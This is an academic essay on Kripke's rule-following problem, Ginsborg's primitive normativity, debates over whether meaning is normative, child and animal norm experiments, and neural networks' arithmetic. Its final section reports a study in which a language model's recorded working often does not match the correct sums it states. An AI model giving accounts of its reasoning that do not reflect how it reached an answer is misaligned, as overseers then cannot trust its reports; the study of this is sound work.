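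Ginsborg still has to distinguish speakers from machines that produce the right noises, and she does so by saying that speakers take their words to be appropriate. Lauer doubts that this is enough. As Reiland summarises the objection, on her account the speaker has a response that she can't explain or justify even to herself, and understanding a word isn't like that. Lauer's paper, *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge*, concludes that Ginsborg's account fails by its own criterion of adequacy.

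Other objections come from cases in which a speaker says something false. Olivia Sultanescu imagines someone who sees an artwork that looks convincingly like a table and calls it a table. He has made a mistake, although he has done what he was disposed to do and to regard as appropriate. Reiland has a good answer on Ginsborg's behalf. The man is wrong about the object, but he has used the word "table" correctly to say what he mistakenly believes.

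Reiland's own objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone sees a table and calls it an artwork in order to deceive a friend. She isn't exercising her disposition to say "artwork" when she sees artworks, and she doesn't find the word fitting. Yet the lie can work only if "artwork" has its usual meaning. Ginsborg could say that the woman keeps her disposition while she is lying, as a glass stays fragile on its shelf. But this doesn't explain what makes the word she utters *now* a use with that meaning. Reiland concludes that the account suits thinking, and activities like continuing a series, better than it suits speech, because he believes that deliberate misuse isn't possible there. (A child could surely say 43 as a joke, though.)

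Ginsborg thinks that an adult who can cite the rule "add two" still takes 42 to fit the earlier numbers, and that the adult's ability to justify answers by the rule depends on this. This is plausible for counting by twos, but less clear when someone applies a rule deliberately. A student given the formula *n*² − *n* + 41 writes 61 after 41, 43, 47 and 53 because she has worked it out, and 61 may not strike her as fitting the other numbers at all.

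Ginsborg allows for some cases like this. If Jones stipulates that "*" is to mean quus, he will answer 5 to 68 * 57 without finding 5 primitively appropriate. She says the stipulation is then part of what makes him mean quus, and she restricts her definition to words that people can pick up as children learn their first language. She can also say that the student's sense of fit is still at work in the ordinary arithmetic the student relies on at every step. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the definition less general than it first appeared, because educated people learn many of their words from explanations.

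### From fitting to being correct

Verheggen thinks the main problem is instead that Ginsborg never explains what makes it possible for words to have conditions of correct application. To understand "green", a speaker has to grasp that it applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others. A child who merely finds the word fitting when she sees a spoon doesn't yet grasp this, and it is unclear how she comes to. Verheggen adds that Ginsborg only asserts that the speaker has an awareness the parrot lacks, which comes close to saying that only the speaker understands because only the speaker is able to.

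On Ginsborg's account of conditions of correctness, a use of a word is correct if the speaker is disposed to regard it as appropriate. This lets observers judge when 43 is a mistake, but it doesn't explain how the child herself comes to see it as a mistake rather than as a number that merely fails to fit. That matters because an agent can aim at a standard only if a failure counts as a mistake for that agent. Verheggen agrees with Ginsborg that nobody can mean anything without attitudes of this general kind, but she thinks they have to be attitudes to meaning from the start. On her view, a speaker must have some awareness, perhaps a very inarticulate one, that words have conditions of correct use.

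Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, suggests a different way of filling the gap. He finds two versions of primitive normativity in Ginsborg's description of the counting child. In the *no conception* version, the numbers the child has already said make 42 appropriate, whatever she thinks she is doing. In the *local conception* version, she has an idea of what she is doing but can express it only by giving examples and pointing to what fits.

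Thornton argues that Ginsborg needs the no-conception version to answer Kripke. If the child has even a local conception, the sceptic can ask what makes it a conception of adding two and not of some quus-like alternative. But he thinks this version fails, because unless the child has some idea of what she is trying to do, and might fail to do, her behaviour merely accords with a rule, as the parrot's does.

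Thornton therefore prefers the local conception, which may cover much less than an adult's concept. The child might be able to count by twos only up to 100, or to sort the bright greens of toys but not very dark greens or green glass. Such a conception could help with Jerry Fodor's puzzle about learning. Fodor argued that the only rational way to learn a concept is to form a hypothesis and test it. To learn *green*, a child would have to test the hypothesis that the concept applies to green things, but she can't form that hypothesis unless she already has the concept. Thornton replies that she can compare the way adults use "green" with what she can already pick out by example, and extend her own conception to match. He admits that a local conception is already a kind of concept, so it doesn't explain how a child gets her first one, and that it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic.

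The two versions may not be the only ones. Ginsborg says that the child takes 42 to fit but has no idea what one step has in common with another. Both can be true, since people often see that things go together before they can say what the things have in common. Ginsborg took her model from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty, in which someone who finds an object beautiful thinks everyone ought to respond to it in the same way, but doesn't base this on any concept that the object falls under. Similarly, the child could have a definite thought about 42 without a conception of the pattern.

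Suppose the child slips and says 43, then changes it to 42, though she still can't say why. We would naturally think she was trying to get it right. Thornton could say that she must then have had a local conception of what she was doing, which she could express by repeating the earlier numbers. But if all she can do is repeat them and insist that 42 comes next, it is hard to see how his child differs from Ginsborg's, except that he thinks the sceptic can ask what his child has in mind.

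## Whether "correct" implies "ought"

A child who changes 43 to 42 seems to think she ought to have said 42. On Ginsborg's account, this "ought" is very weak and gives the child no reason to say anything. Many philosophers have drawn a stronger "ought" from Kripke's remark that the relation of meaning to future action is normative. They think anyone who means something by a word is obliged to use it in some ways and not in others. If they are right, a theory that describes only what speakers do, or would do, leaves something out. Such a theory may be enough, though, if calling a use correct merely classifies it.

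### The simple argument

The best-known argument for such an obligation comes from Boghossian's 1989 paper on rule-following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls it the simple argument:

- Premise: If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- Conclusion: If "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

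Applying the word "green" to something means saying that it is green. Someone who asks whether a leaf is green uses the word without applying it.

Almost everyone accepts the premise. The conclusion needs some repair, because nobody could call every green thing green, and it is odd to say that people ought to do the impossible. Saying instead that a speaker ought to apply the word *only* if the thing is green is too weak. Read strictly, it means only that she has no duty to call a red thing green, and she might still be allowed to. Whiting, in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, therefore puts the rule in terms of permission. If "green" means green, a speaker may apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green. It follows that she ought not to apply it to anything else, but she has no duty to name green things.

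### Sorting and prescribing

Anti-normativists object to the step from "correct" to "ought", however one words the conclusion. Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, say that the link between content and conditions of correctness is "normatively innocent". We can sort things into tables and non-tables. If there were a norm that everyone ought to kick tables, then we ought to kick whatever we correctly sorted as a table. But the obligation would come from the norm, and we could still sort things without it. *Semantic Normativity* quotes a similar example from Hattiangadi, in which a girl called Niblet may be the "correct" height (for a fairground ride, say), but it doesn't follow that she ought to pursue that height regardless of what she wants.

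Boghossian came to agree with his critics about language. In *Is Meaning Normative?*, he writes that "correct" in the simple argument may just mean "true", and he sees nothing obviously normative about truth. He still thinks a theory of meaning must correctly identify which things a word applies to, but he regrets having called this requirement "the normativity of meaning".

Defenders of the argument often appeal to Gideon Rosen's distinction between a performance's being correct and the features that make it correct. A pianist plays the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly if she plays certain notes. Saying that she played those notes only describes what she did, whereas calling the performance correct adds that it has what makes a performance of that piece correct. Perhaps "true" likewise describes a statement and "correct" evaluates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this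 shows only that correctness in language *could* be normative. The normative and descriptive notions apply to exactly the same uses of "green", so a normativist still has to explain why a theory of meaning needs the normative one.

### A lie about a sum

Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, imagines a woman who wants to cheat her grandmother, who is trusting and bad at arithmetic. When the grandmother asks what 57 + 68 is, the woman says 325. She knows her answer is incorrect, but the lie depends on her meaning plus by "+". She has probably done something morally wrong, but it is much less clear that she has broken an obligation that comes from the meaning of "+".

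Anti-normativists can explain the "ought" by what the speaker wants. If she wanted to tell the truth, she should have said 125, but since she wanted to cheat, she should have said something else. Boghossian compares this to advising someone who wants to stay dry to carry an umbrella in the rain. Any fact can give rise to such an "ought" when someone has a suitable desire, and nobody concludes that rain is normative. The wish to communicate easily can give rise to an "ought" in the same way. Kiesselbach (2020) suspects that anti-normativists rely here on an assumption associated with Hume, roughly that nothing moves people to act without a desire.

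Kripke's own sentence was conditional too, since he wrote that he should answer 125 "if I intend to accord with my past meaning of '+'". Ginsborg points out that Boghossian omits this clause, and she argues that Kripke was concerned with whether an answer accords with the speaker's past, not with whether it is true.

Whiting responds to the case of the liar by arguing that semantic obligations are real, but that other considerations can outweigh them. If calling a blue thing "red" were the only way to save your children's lives, you should do it, but the obligation would still exist, just as a promise still exists when an emergency makes it right to break it. Hattiangadi objects that a lack of interest can't cancel a real obligation, yet a speaker doesn't seem to have an obligation to apply her words correctly if neither she nor her audience cares whether what she says is true. Whiting replies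 that the speaker does have this obligation, but that breaking it isn't very serious.

Verheggen tests this answer by imagining someone who points at a green lawn and says "This grass is red" simply because she feels like it. We might call the speaker silly or misleading, but Verheggen can't see what purely semantic criticism the speaker deserves, since she chose the sentence precisely because of what she means by "red". This seems right, and it leaves Whiting with an obligation that is hard to distinguish from the fact that the statement is false. Whiting equates the normativity of meaning with the claim that people ought to assert only what is true. His critics can accept that rule but say that it governs assertion, as other rules govern promising, and isn't part of what any word means.

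Other normativists avoid the problem by separating the correct use of a word from truth. Whiting discusses their examples, though he rejects their view. Mike sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat and calls it a "vixen". He has said something true, but he seems to be misusing the word. Bekki, who takes a male cat for a female fox and calls it a "vixen", seems to be using the word properly even though what she says is false. On this view, speakers ought to use words according to their meanings, which they can do even when they are wrong about the facts. Buleandra (2008), in *Normativity and correctness*, similarly denies that normativists such as Kripke and Brandom make speaking truthfully a condition of speaking meaningfully.

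A speaker who regularly says "arcane" where other people would say "ancient" may just mean *ancient* by it, in which case she hasn't violated anything. Alan Millar replies that she has committed herself to a shared practice if she is disposed to change her usage when she learns how others use the word. But he doesn't think it follows that she *ought* to use it their way, because she may have good reasons to withdraw from the practice.

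### When speakers cannot ignore meaning

Gampel and Verheggen take an intermediate position. They agree that what a speaker ought to say depends on her aims, but they think meaning differs from facts like the weather. If you don't mind getting wet, you can ignore the rain, and it will still be raining. Verheggen argues that speakers can't be indifferent in this way to what their words mean. The woman who cheats her grandmother has to take account of the right answer to avoid giving it. If the meaning of "+" never made any difference to what she should say, whatever her aims were, she wouldn't mean plus by it. Gampel similarly thinks that facts about meaning are essentially able to justify the use of a word, while rain justifies carrying an umbrella only because people happen to want to stay dry.

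The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the two cases differ, since someone might want only to say something meaningful and not care whether it is correct. If she shouts a number at random, the meaning of "+" doesn't determine which number she should shout. This is a good objection to Verheggen's claim that meaning *always* guides what a speaker should say, but it doesn't show that someone could be indifferent to correctness in everything she said and still mean something.

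Suppose the woman loses concentration and blurts out 125. Her answer is correct, but for her it is a mistake, because she was trying to give a wrong one. The standard of correctness for her answers is therefore different from the one she is aiming at. She has to know the first standard in order to lie, but she isn't trying to meet it. So even when a standard of correctness is undisputed, we can't tell from it whether anyone is aiming at it.

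### Norms that come before meaning

The simple argument moves from what a word means to what a speaker ought to do. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish this from the claim that norms *determine* meaning, so that "green" means green because certain norms are in force for its use. Brandom makes the second kind of claim, since he explains what people mean in terms of what they are committed and entitled to.

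Lies are less of a problem for norms that determine meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ice hockey, whose rules forbid spearing (jabbing an opponent with the stick). A player who spears someone on purpose is still playing hockey, and the referee penalises him because the rule applies to him whether or not he means to obey it. The woman who says 325 might be breaking a rule for "+" in the same way, without changing what "+" means.

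However, hockey players can read their rules in a language they already understand. If words got their meanings from rules that speakers had to understand first, the regress of interpretations would return. We could stop the regress by saying that the rules apply to speakers whatever they think of them, as a country's laws apply to people who have never accepted them. But we would still have to explain what puts the rules in force. The philosopher W. V. Quine also warned that if a rule is only implicit in what people do, the word "rule" may be no more than "an idle label".

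### What it means to say that belief aims at truth

The woman who says 325 believes that the answer is 125. She can state that the answer is 325 while knowing that this is false, but she couldn't believe it while knowing that it is false. Philosophers often describe this by saying that belief aims at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, they use this idea to explain why people can't believe things at will and why it is odd to say "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining."

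Boghossian thinks that one ought to believe something only if it is true, and that this "ought" doesn't depend on anyone's desires. He thinks assertion involves no such "ought". Nor does merely entertaining the thought that the sum is 325. In *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, Engel (2005) calls it a truism that anyone who believes something takes it to be true. Boghossian's claim goes further, and it depends on what "aim" means.

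If belief's aim is an intention, the believer is trying to believe only what is true. This fits someone checking a long sum, but it hardly fits someone who looks out of the window and finds herself believing that it is raining. If the aim is a function, nobody needs to intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparison with maps, in which a map that shows a river in the wrong place is incorrect because maps are for representing the world, even though a map has no intentions. This "ought" applies to the map or the belief, so it doesn't have to guide anyone. On a third reading, the aim is a constitutive norm, which means that a state of mind is a belief rather than, say, a hope partly because it is subject to the norm of truth.

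Glüer and Wikforss object that such a norm can't guide anyone. To apply "believe this only if it is true", you first have to decide whether it is true, and by then you have already formed the belief. Boghossian had earlier compared the norm of truth to the stock traders' rule "buy low and sell high". Traders can't follow this rule directly, because they can't see whether today's price is low compared with the price they will sell at. Instead they try to comply with it by following other rules, such as ones based on technical indicators. In the same way, people try to believe what is true by believing what the evidence supports. This suggests an answer to the objection, but traders want to make money, so the example doesn't show that a standard can apply regardless of what people want.

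The map and the hockey player are better examples of a standard that applies without any intention to meet it. But the map's standard comes from the people who make and use maps, and an error on the map isn't a mistake for the map, whereas a false belief usually is a mistake for the person who has it. If she thinks the sum is 115 and then finds that it is 125, she normally changes her mind without having to decide that she wants the truth. Belief is therefore a more plausible case of aiming at a standard than speech is, since a speaker can knowingly say something false.

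Even if belief has a norm of truth, it may not follow that meaning or content does, because people can also hope or imagine the things they believe. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian attributes the norm to belief itself. He also takes a more moderate view of correctness, on which calling a belief correct evaluates it without prescribing what anyone ought to believe. Suppose George Mallory never reached the summit of Everest but left convincing evidence that he had. Given what she knows, someone with that evidence ought to believe he reached it, but her belief is incorrect and in that sense defective. On this view, "correct" implies more than the anti-normativists allow, but it does not imply "ought".

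### If the anti-normativists are right

Dispositionalists would gain the most from anti-normativism. Kripke's complaint that they explain only what Jones *will* say is much weaker if meaning plus never implied that he *should* say 125. They would still have to explain why 115 is incorrect when he writes it late at night, since they need to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even if no one is obliged to give the correct ones. Boghossian now thinks the hardest problem is how Jones's grasp of "+" can justify his answer in a way he is aware of. Anti-normativism doesn't solve that problem either.

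If "correct" does not imply "ought", Millikan's account would change very little, because a hoverfly that chases a pebble has failed at what its mechanism is for even if it had no duty to succeed. Kripke's sceptic would have to give up the normativity condition, at least if it concerns obligations, but could still ask what makes 125 rather than 5 the answer that accords with what Jones meant. The paradox would therefore remain, and so would a reason to want Kripke's appeal to the community. Jones's neighbours could also still criticise him for practical reasons, such as wanting to rely on his sums.

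Brandom's account is more at risk. His norms come before meaning, so he could accept that the simple argument fails. But Glüer and Wikforss also reject norms that determine content. Without those norms, Brandom can describe only creatures that punish one another, which is close to the dispositional theory that Hattiangadi thinks he really has. Pettit depends less on obligations, because his creatures can treat a disagreement as a sign of interference without thinking that anyone has broken a rule.

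If "correct" doesn't imply "ought", non-reductionists can no longer use a quick argument against reducing meaning to natural facts. Verheggen doesn't need that argument, because she thinks that nobody can reduce even the uncontroversial fact that words have conditions of correct application. McDowell would have more to revise, since he says that learning what a word means "obliges us" to judge and speak in certain ways.

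Ginsborg doesn't derive her "ought" from truth, so the objections to the simple argument don't apply to it. But they weaken one of her reasons for adding a sense of appropriateness to Jones's dispositions, because an anti-normativist can call 115 incorrect just by sorting his answers into those that are sums and those that aren't. She could reply that we can sort a parrot's squawks in the same way without making any of them a mistake for the parrot.

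## Whether children and animals show a sense of correctness before they grasp rules

Ginsborg's reply works only if children differ from the parrot in the way she describes, which is partly a question for psychologists. The child in her example finds 42 fitting before grasping a rule, whereas Sellars and Davidson hold that a child can recognise mistakes only after other people have trained her or talked with her. It therefore matters when children start treating responses as right or wrong, and what they already know by then.

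Watching children do the right thing doesn't show whether they have a sense of correctness. As Schmidt and Rakoczy point out in *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms* (2023), a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward may not be following the rules of chess. Interviews work only with children who can talk well, so many researchers have instead looked at what children do when somebody else does something wrong.

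### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds in Germany. In one task, an adult taught the child a new game called "daxing", which meant pushing a block across a board into a gutter with a bat made from two pieces of wood. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented both actions as equally good, without naming a game, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

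The three-year-olds often said things like "No! It does not go like this!", and did so significantly more when tilting the board was a mistake. The two-year-olds did not show this difference in such language. But if we also count commands such as "Take the stick!", children of both ages protested more when Max made a mistake. He did the same thing in both conditions, so a simple dislike of tilting can't explain the difference.

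The adult had more or less told these children which action was wrong. In a second experiment, 24 other three-year-olds built with some blocks, then learned a game in which one block served as a die and its colour determined whether a player could put another block through a hole in a wall. Max then just built with the blocks. The children protested if he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. Building was the usual thing to do with blocks, so the children weren't protesting because it was strange. In a simpler version, 24 two-year-olds also protested more when Max had said he was joining in, though they gave him commands rather than telling him he was wrong.

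*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so experiments like these reveal little about how children come to understand social norms. That may be true, but it matters less for a theory of correctness. Writing 1004 after 1000 in the series "+2" is a mistake, even though it breaks no social norm in any obvious sense.

### Other reasons to protest

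Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, accept that the children may have noticed that something was wrong, but suggest other explanations for what they said. Max was disobeying the adult who had introduced the game, and the children may have been taking her side. When the researchers repeated the experiment, many children first looked to the adult, and intervened only when she ignored them. The children may also have thought Max couldn't manage the game and wanted to help him. Or they may have been reacting to the mismatch between what he said he would do and what he did, which also occurred in the block-building experiment.

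A study of Turkish two- and three-year-olds by Tuncgenc and colleagues bears on the suggestion about helping. A puppet whose hands were tied together tried twice to assemble the bat, complained that it couldn't, tilted the board instead and announced that it had daxed. The children offered this puppet more help than one that was merely unwilling, but they used words like "wrong" just as much with both. Such words therefore don't show whether a child is blaming someone or helping. Even so, a child who helps a puppet to dax properly must have some idea of what daxing properly is. The study is one of the few of this kind from outside Germany. Tuncgenc and colleagues suggest that different cultures may share the basic features of norms and their enforcement, though that is a lot to conclude from so few countries.

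To test the effect of a mismatch, Brandl and colleagues acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five, nearly all of whom could state the rules for traffic lights. When a figure said it was going to cross the road and then crossed on red, five children (14%) commented, and only one said it wasn't allowed. When a figure said it would cross the road but walked across a yard instead, 15 children (41%) commented, and six used terms such as "wrong" or "have to". The story format does not seem to explain why so few commented on the red light, because when the researchers acted out daxing with toy figures for 32 children, 15 objected in such terms, about as often as in the original experiment.

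These results show that children may say "wrong" when nobody has broken the rule the experimenter had in mind, but they don't show that the children were only surprised. A child could reasonably regard it as a mistake when someone says she will cross the road and then doesn't.

### A norm from a single action

A mismatch between the puppet's words and actions can't explain the results of Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, because their puppet never said what it was going to do. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the second, an adult found some junk on the child's chair and put it in a trash bag. Later an adult took out, for example, a damaged snail shell and a piece of wood, laughed, and pushed the shell along with the wood. Some children saw her do this as a demonstration, while others saw a stranger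 at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!" The puppet then moved the shell in a different way.

The table shows how many times, on average, children protested over four trials.

| What the child saw | Tools from the adult's own bag | Junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger's deliberate action | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger's accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

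There is no right way to push a snail shell, and nobody had told these children there was one. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds readily infer norms where none exist. But the protest rates were low, and the researchers had excluded three children from each experiment for never correcting or helping the puppet during a warm-up.

The children are less likely to have been trying to please an authority, since the stranger gave no instructions, or to help, since the puppet got much the same result as the adult. Surprise is harder to rule out. People tend to repeat deliberate actions more than accidental ones, so a child who had seen a deliberate action had more reason to expect it again.

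The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment, reported in Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello's *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011). Children protested more when the adult had seemed to recognise the action than when she had seemed to make it up, whether or not she was teaching them. They may have been looking for the way things are done, but people are also likely to repeat an established action.

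Even if the children judged the puppet wrong, they may have been applying a rule. A three-year-old could silently conclude that one pushes shells with the long end of the wood, and then apply that rule to the puppet. The experiment shows that children don't need someone else to state a rule, which is less than Ginsborg claims. It also doesn't count against Sellars, because by the age of three these children had probably received a lot of correction.

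### Before the second birthday

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, tested much younger children, with 60 infants in each of two experiments. In the first, an adult presented an action either as an existing game or as something she had just thought of. When a puppet then did something else, infants intervened in 22% of trials if the action had been presented as a game and 8% if it hadn't. But they mostly intervened by handing over or pointing at objects, so they may just have been helping the puppet do what they expected it to do.

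The second experiment let the infants undo what the puppet had done. An adult put a toy pig in one box and a toy horse in another. She told some infants that the pig "must go in here", and others that it could go in either box and that this was where she put it. The puppet then put each animal in the other box. Infants corrected the puppet in 26% of trials if the adult had said "must", and in 10% if she had said either box would do. Both groups had copied her placements about equally often, and they moved the animals for their own purposes about equally often.

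This is better evidence of a judgement of error, because infants in both groups had seen the pig go into the same box. It isn't decisive, because an infant who understands that the pig could go in either box also has less reason to be surprised when it goes in the other one. The infants' understanding of language may also matter. In the first experiment, infants intervened more in the game condition if their parents thought they understood more expressions like "wrong" and "This is how it is done!", even after the researchers adjusted for their understanding of other words. In the second, this link disappeared after the same adjustment. So children start correcting others when they can say very little, but perhaps not before they have begun to understand what adults say about right and wrong.

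Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012), in *Eighteen- and 24-month-old infants correct others in anticipation of action mistakes*, found that infants intervene when an adult is about to make a mistake. The researchers interpret this as unsolicited help, which requires the infant to know what the adult wants but not to hold the adult to any rule. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, with a mixed outcome.

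With younger babies, researchers have to rely on measures such as how long they look at something. Babies look longer at unequal distributions of resources, and in some experiments they prefer puppets that help others over puppets that hinder them. But attempts to replicate the preference for helpers have had mixed results. Schmidt and Rakoczy also argue that looking times can't in principle distinguish an expectation about what someone *will* do from one about what she *ought* to do.

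### Telling surprise from a judgement of error

Someone who is merely surprised changes her predictions, as astronomers did when Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, but a person who thinks someone else has made a mistake wants the action to change. A test therefore needs to show whether the child thinks her own prediction or the other person's action should be corrected.

In a 2009 experiment by Rakoczy and Tomasello, which Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds heard one character talk about another's actions. If the speaker misdescribed what the actor was doing, the children corrected the speaker. If the speaker told the actor to do something and he didn't do it, they corrected the actor. Words and actions failed to match in both cases, so surprise at the mismatch doesn't explain why the children corrected different people. The result is probably the strongest evidence that children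 of this age judge some things to be errors, although they can already talk.

A stricter test would separate what is wrong from what is unexpected. A puppet could make the same mistake in every game. By the tenth game the child should expect it, so if she still objects, she is probably objecting to the mistake itself. Another puppet could make a move that is unusual but allowed. If the child stares at it but doesn't correct it, she can tell an unexpected move from a wrong one. To rule out a wish for approval, the adult could leave the room or praise the wrong move. The test could also check whether the child corrects her own mistakes when she thinks nobody is watching.

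### Learning to count

None of this would show whether the child had an unspoken rule. Ginsborg's counting example helps because we can test separately for its rule, "add two". In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, she cites Thijs Pollmann's 2003 work on how children acquire number words, and notes that reciting the numbers seems to some extent to come before understanding what they mean. If so, children can continue the sequence before they could justify their next step by arithmetic.

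That supports only part of her description. A child who says 42 without understanding addition may find it fitting, or may just say it. The child may also have picked up a rule about the number words, such as going through "one" to "nine" after each new ten. A child who says "twenty-ten" after "twenty-nine" has probably continued a learned pattern, but her fluency doesn't tell us whether "twenty-ten" seems right to her.

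The puppet experiments used games rather than number sequences, but researchers could adapt them. They could choose children who count by twos but can't yet say what 40 plus 2 is, and have a puppet say 43 after 40. If the children objected even when the puppet's error was predictable, their objection wouldn't depend on the rule "add two".

If children didn't protest when someone said 43 instead of 42, that would not refute Ginsborg, because on her account a child can find 42 fitting without judging 43 to be a mistake. Experiments on protest therefore test for more than primitive normativity requires. A child could also stay silent out of shyness.

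### Whether animals can find a response fitting

If a sense of fit requires neither rules nor language, other animals might have it too. In *Animal Normativity*, Danón (2019) develops this suggestion but doesn't claim that the evidence establishes it. On a demanding view like the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's, a creature responds to norms only if it can step back from its own motives and ask whether it should act on them, which few animals, if any, can do. Danón thinks primitive normativity requires only that a creature assess what it or another is doing now. Kristin Andrews and her colleagues add that such animals must be able to tell members of their group from outsiders and have a sense of "how *we* do things around here".

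Extending Ginsborg's notion of a sense of correctness to animals is complicated, because she introduced it to explain what a parrot lacks. Danón notes that Ginsborg also thinks a creature with this sense must have a concept of what is appropriate. So an animal doesn't qualify merely by responding reliably to a change in behaviour.

Danón's main example is how chimpanzees treat their young. Adults let infants jump on them and steal their food. When an adult is aggressive towards an infant, other females often protest loudly even though nobody has harmed them. Danón suggests that these females may find the aggression inappropriate without having a general thought such as "one must not hurt infants".

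Schmidt and Rakoczy are more sceptical. Chimpanzees shown films of another group looked longer at scenes of infanticide than at other scenes, but didn't become more agitated. The films differed in many ways, so the chimpanzees may simply have found those scenes more interesting or unusual. The chimpanzees that break up fights are mostly high-ranking, and they benefit from a peaceful group. In a controlled experiment, chimpanzees punished a thief who took their own food but not one who stole from someone else.

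Researchers disagree in a similar way about animal groups with different customs. Neighbouring groups of chimpanzees crack nuts in different ways, and one female who changed groups adopted her new group's method. She may have come to see it as the right way to do things there, or she may have found that it worked better or copied a dominant animal.

Danón distinguishes primitive normativity from *robust ought-thoughts*, which represent how things should be even when they aren't that way. These require an ability to think about what isn't the case, which the psychologist Josef Perner dates to around age two in children. Danón discusses a case from Arnhem Zoo, where the chimpanzees got no evening food until all of them had come indoors. One night two adolescent females stayed out late, and keepers put them in a separate room to protect them. The next morning the rest of the colony chased and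 bit them. Danón says this seems easier to explain if the others had a general idea of when everyone should come in, but she admits that they might just have marked the two as animals to attack. The others had also had to wait for their dinner, so a grudge would explain the attack too.

She thinks better evidence would come from animals that could follow a picture or map showing where things *ought* to go. Chimpanzees can use a scale model to find hidden objects, but that shows only that they can learn from it where things are.

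A fair test for a sense of fit shouldn't require speech. The two-year-olds in the simpler game never told Max he was wrong, but Rakoczy and colleagues still credited them with some awareness of the rules because they protested more when the same act was a mistake. Researchers could look for the same contrast in chimpanzees, using a harmless act that the animals have seen equally often in both settings.

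## Which rule a trained neural network has learned

Psychologists have to infer from behaviour which rule, if any, a child or a chimpanzee has learned. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can find out much more. A network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights until the outputs mostly match a finite list of examples. Researchers can choose the examples, run the trained network on any input, and read or alter the numbers inside it while it runs. Kripke's sceptic granted Jones all the facts about his past, his dispositions and his mind, and researchers can get a nearly comparable set of facts about a small network.

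### Sums longer than any in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat a network's training examples as the counterpart of Jones's past sums. They took several language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues, and trained them further on addition problems with numbers up to a certain length. Then they tested the models on longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of sums that came out exactly right. (The figure in each name is the number of weights, in millions or billions.)

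| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

The first four rows look a little like quus, with addition up to a limit and something else after it. Kripke's argument doesn't predict what anyone will answer, although Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse. The sceptic's question arises even if Jones always gives the sum, so a perfect score on longer numbers would not have answered it, as Barman and colleagues say about finite tests in general.

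The collapse also doesn't show that the models learned a quus-like rule. They may have learned part of how to add and had trouble reading long numbers. The last row supports this explanation, because column markers raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34% even though they indicate only which digits line up, not how to carry. Barman and colleagues accept that longer numbers test both the ability to represent numbers and the ability to add them.

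Some networks don't collapse at all. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with only 321 weights that multiplies numbers 683 times as long as those in its training, with every tested answer exactly right. Its designers laid out the problem so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring digits. This is close to Jared Warren's idea of a composite disposition to add column by column. But other rules also fit the training examples, and the network learned this one largely because of the layout its designers chose, just as Ginsborg's parrot goes on by colour because of an inborn tendency.

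### A rule stated in the prompt

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models the rule. At each step, a model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carried 1, write the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, and delete the digits it had used. For 95 + 17, the first step gives 12, so the model writes 2 and carries 1. The second gives 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. No digits are left, so it puts the carried 1 in front and gets 112. The models had to record their progress after every step and then state the sum.

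This test covered five models, with 100 problems at each length from 5 to 35 digits. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits but only 39% at 35. The accuracy of Meta's larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Adding longer numbers requires repeating the same rule more times.

At 5 digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came from a correct execution of the rule. A typical failure was 55,900 + 40,560. The model deleted the right digits at each step, but it always wrote 0 in the answer, whatever the digits added up to. By the end, its record implied that the sum was 100,000. It then answered 96,460, which is correct. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own last recorded step. (An appendix to the paper says that even lenient scoring found no correct executions, which is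 hard to reconcile with the 24. On either count, most of the correct sums did not come from the recorded steps.)

The answer 96,460 accords with the rule, but the model did not follow the rule as stated, because the steps it wrote lead to a different number. Marking only the answers would not have revealed this. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then makes up the working does something similar.

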